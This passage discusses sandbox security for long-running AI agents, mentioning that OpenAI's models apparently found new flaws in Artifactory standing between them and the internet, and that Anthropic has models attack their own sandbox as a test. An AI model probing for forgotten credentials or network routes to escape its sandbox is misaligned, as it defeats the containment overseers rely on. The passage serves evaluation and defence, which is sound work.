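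This makes small oversights more dangerous. A forgotten password or an unused network route might sit in a malware laboratory for years because no sample happens to look for it, but an agent working for a day or more has time to find it. Obscurity also offers less protection than it did when an attacker had to decide in advance that a particular analyst's tool was worth studying. OpenAI's models found new flaws in Artifactory because it stood between them and the internet. However, JFrog reported that the full chain of events took three million GPU-hours.

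Evaluators also can't show that a sandbox is secure by running ordinary tasks in it, just as EnCase's customers couldn't learn how the software handled hostile disks by copying normal ones. Anthropic's practice of having the model attack its own sandbox first is a better test. The result applies mainly to that model and configuration, so evaluators need to repeat the test when either changes.
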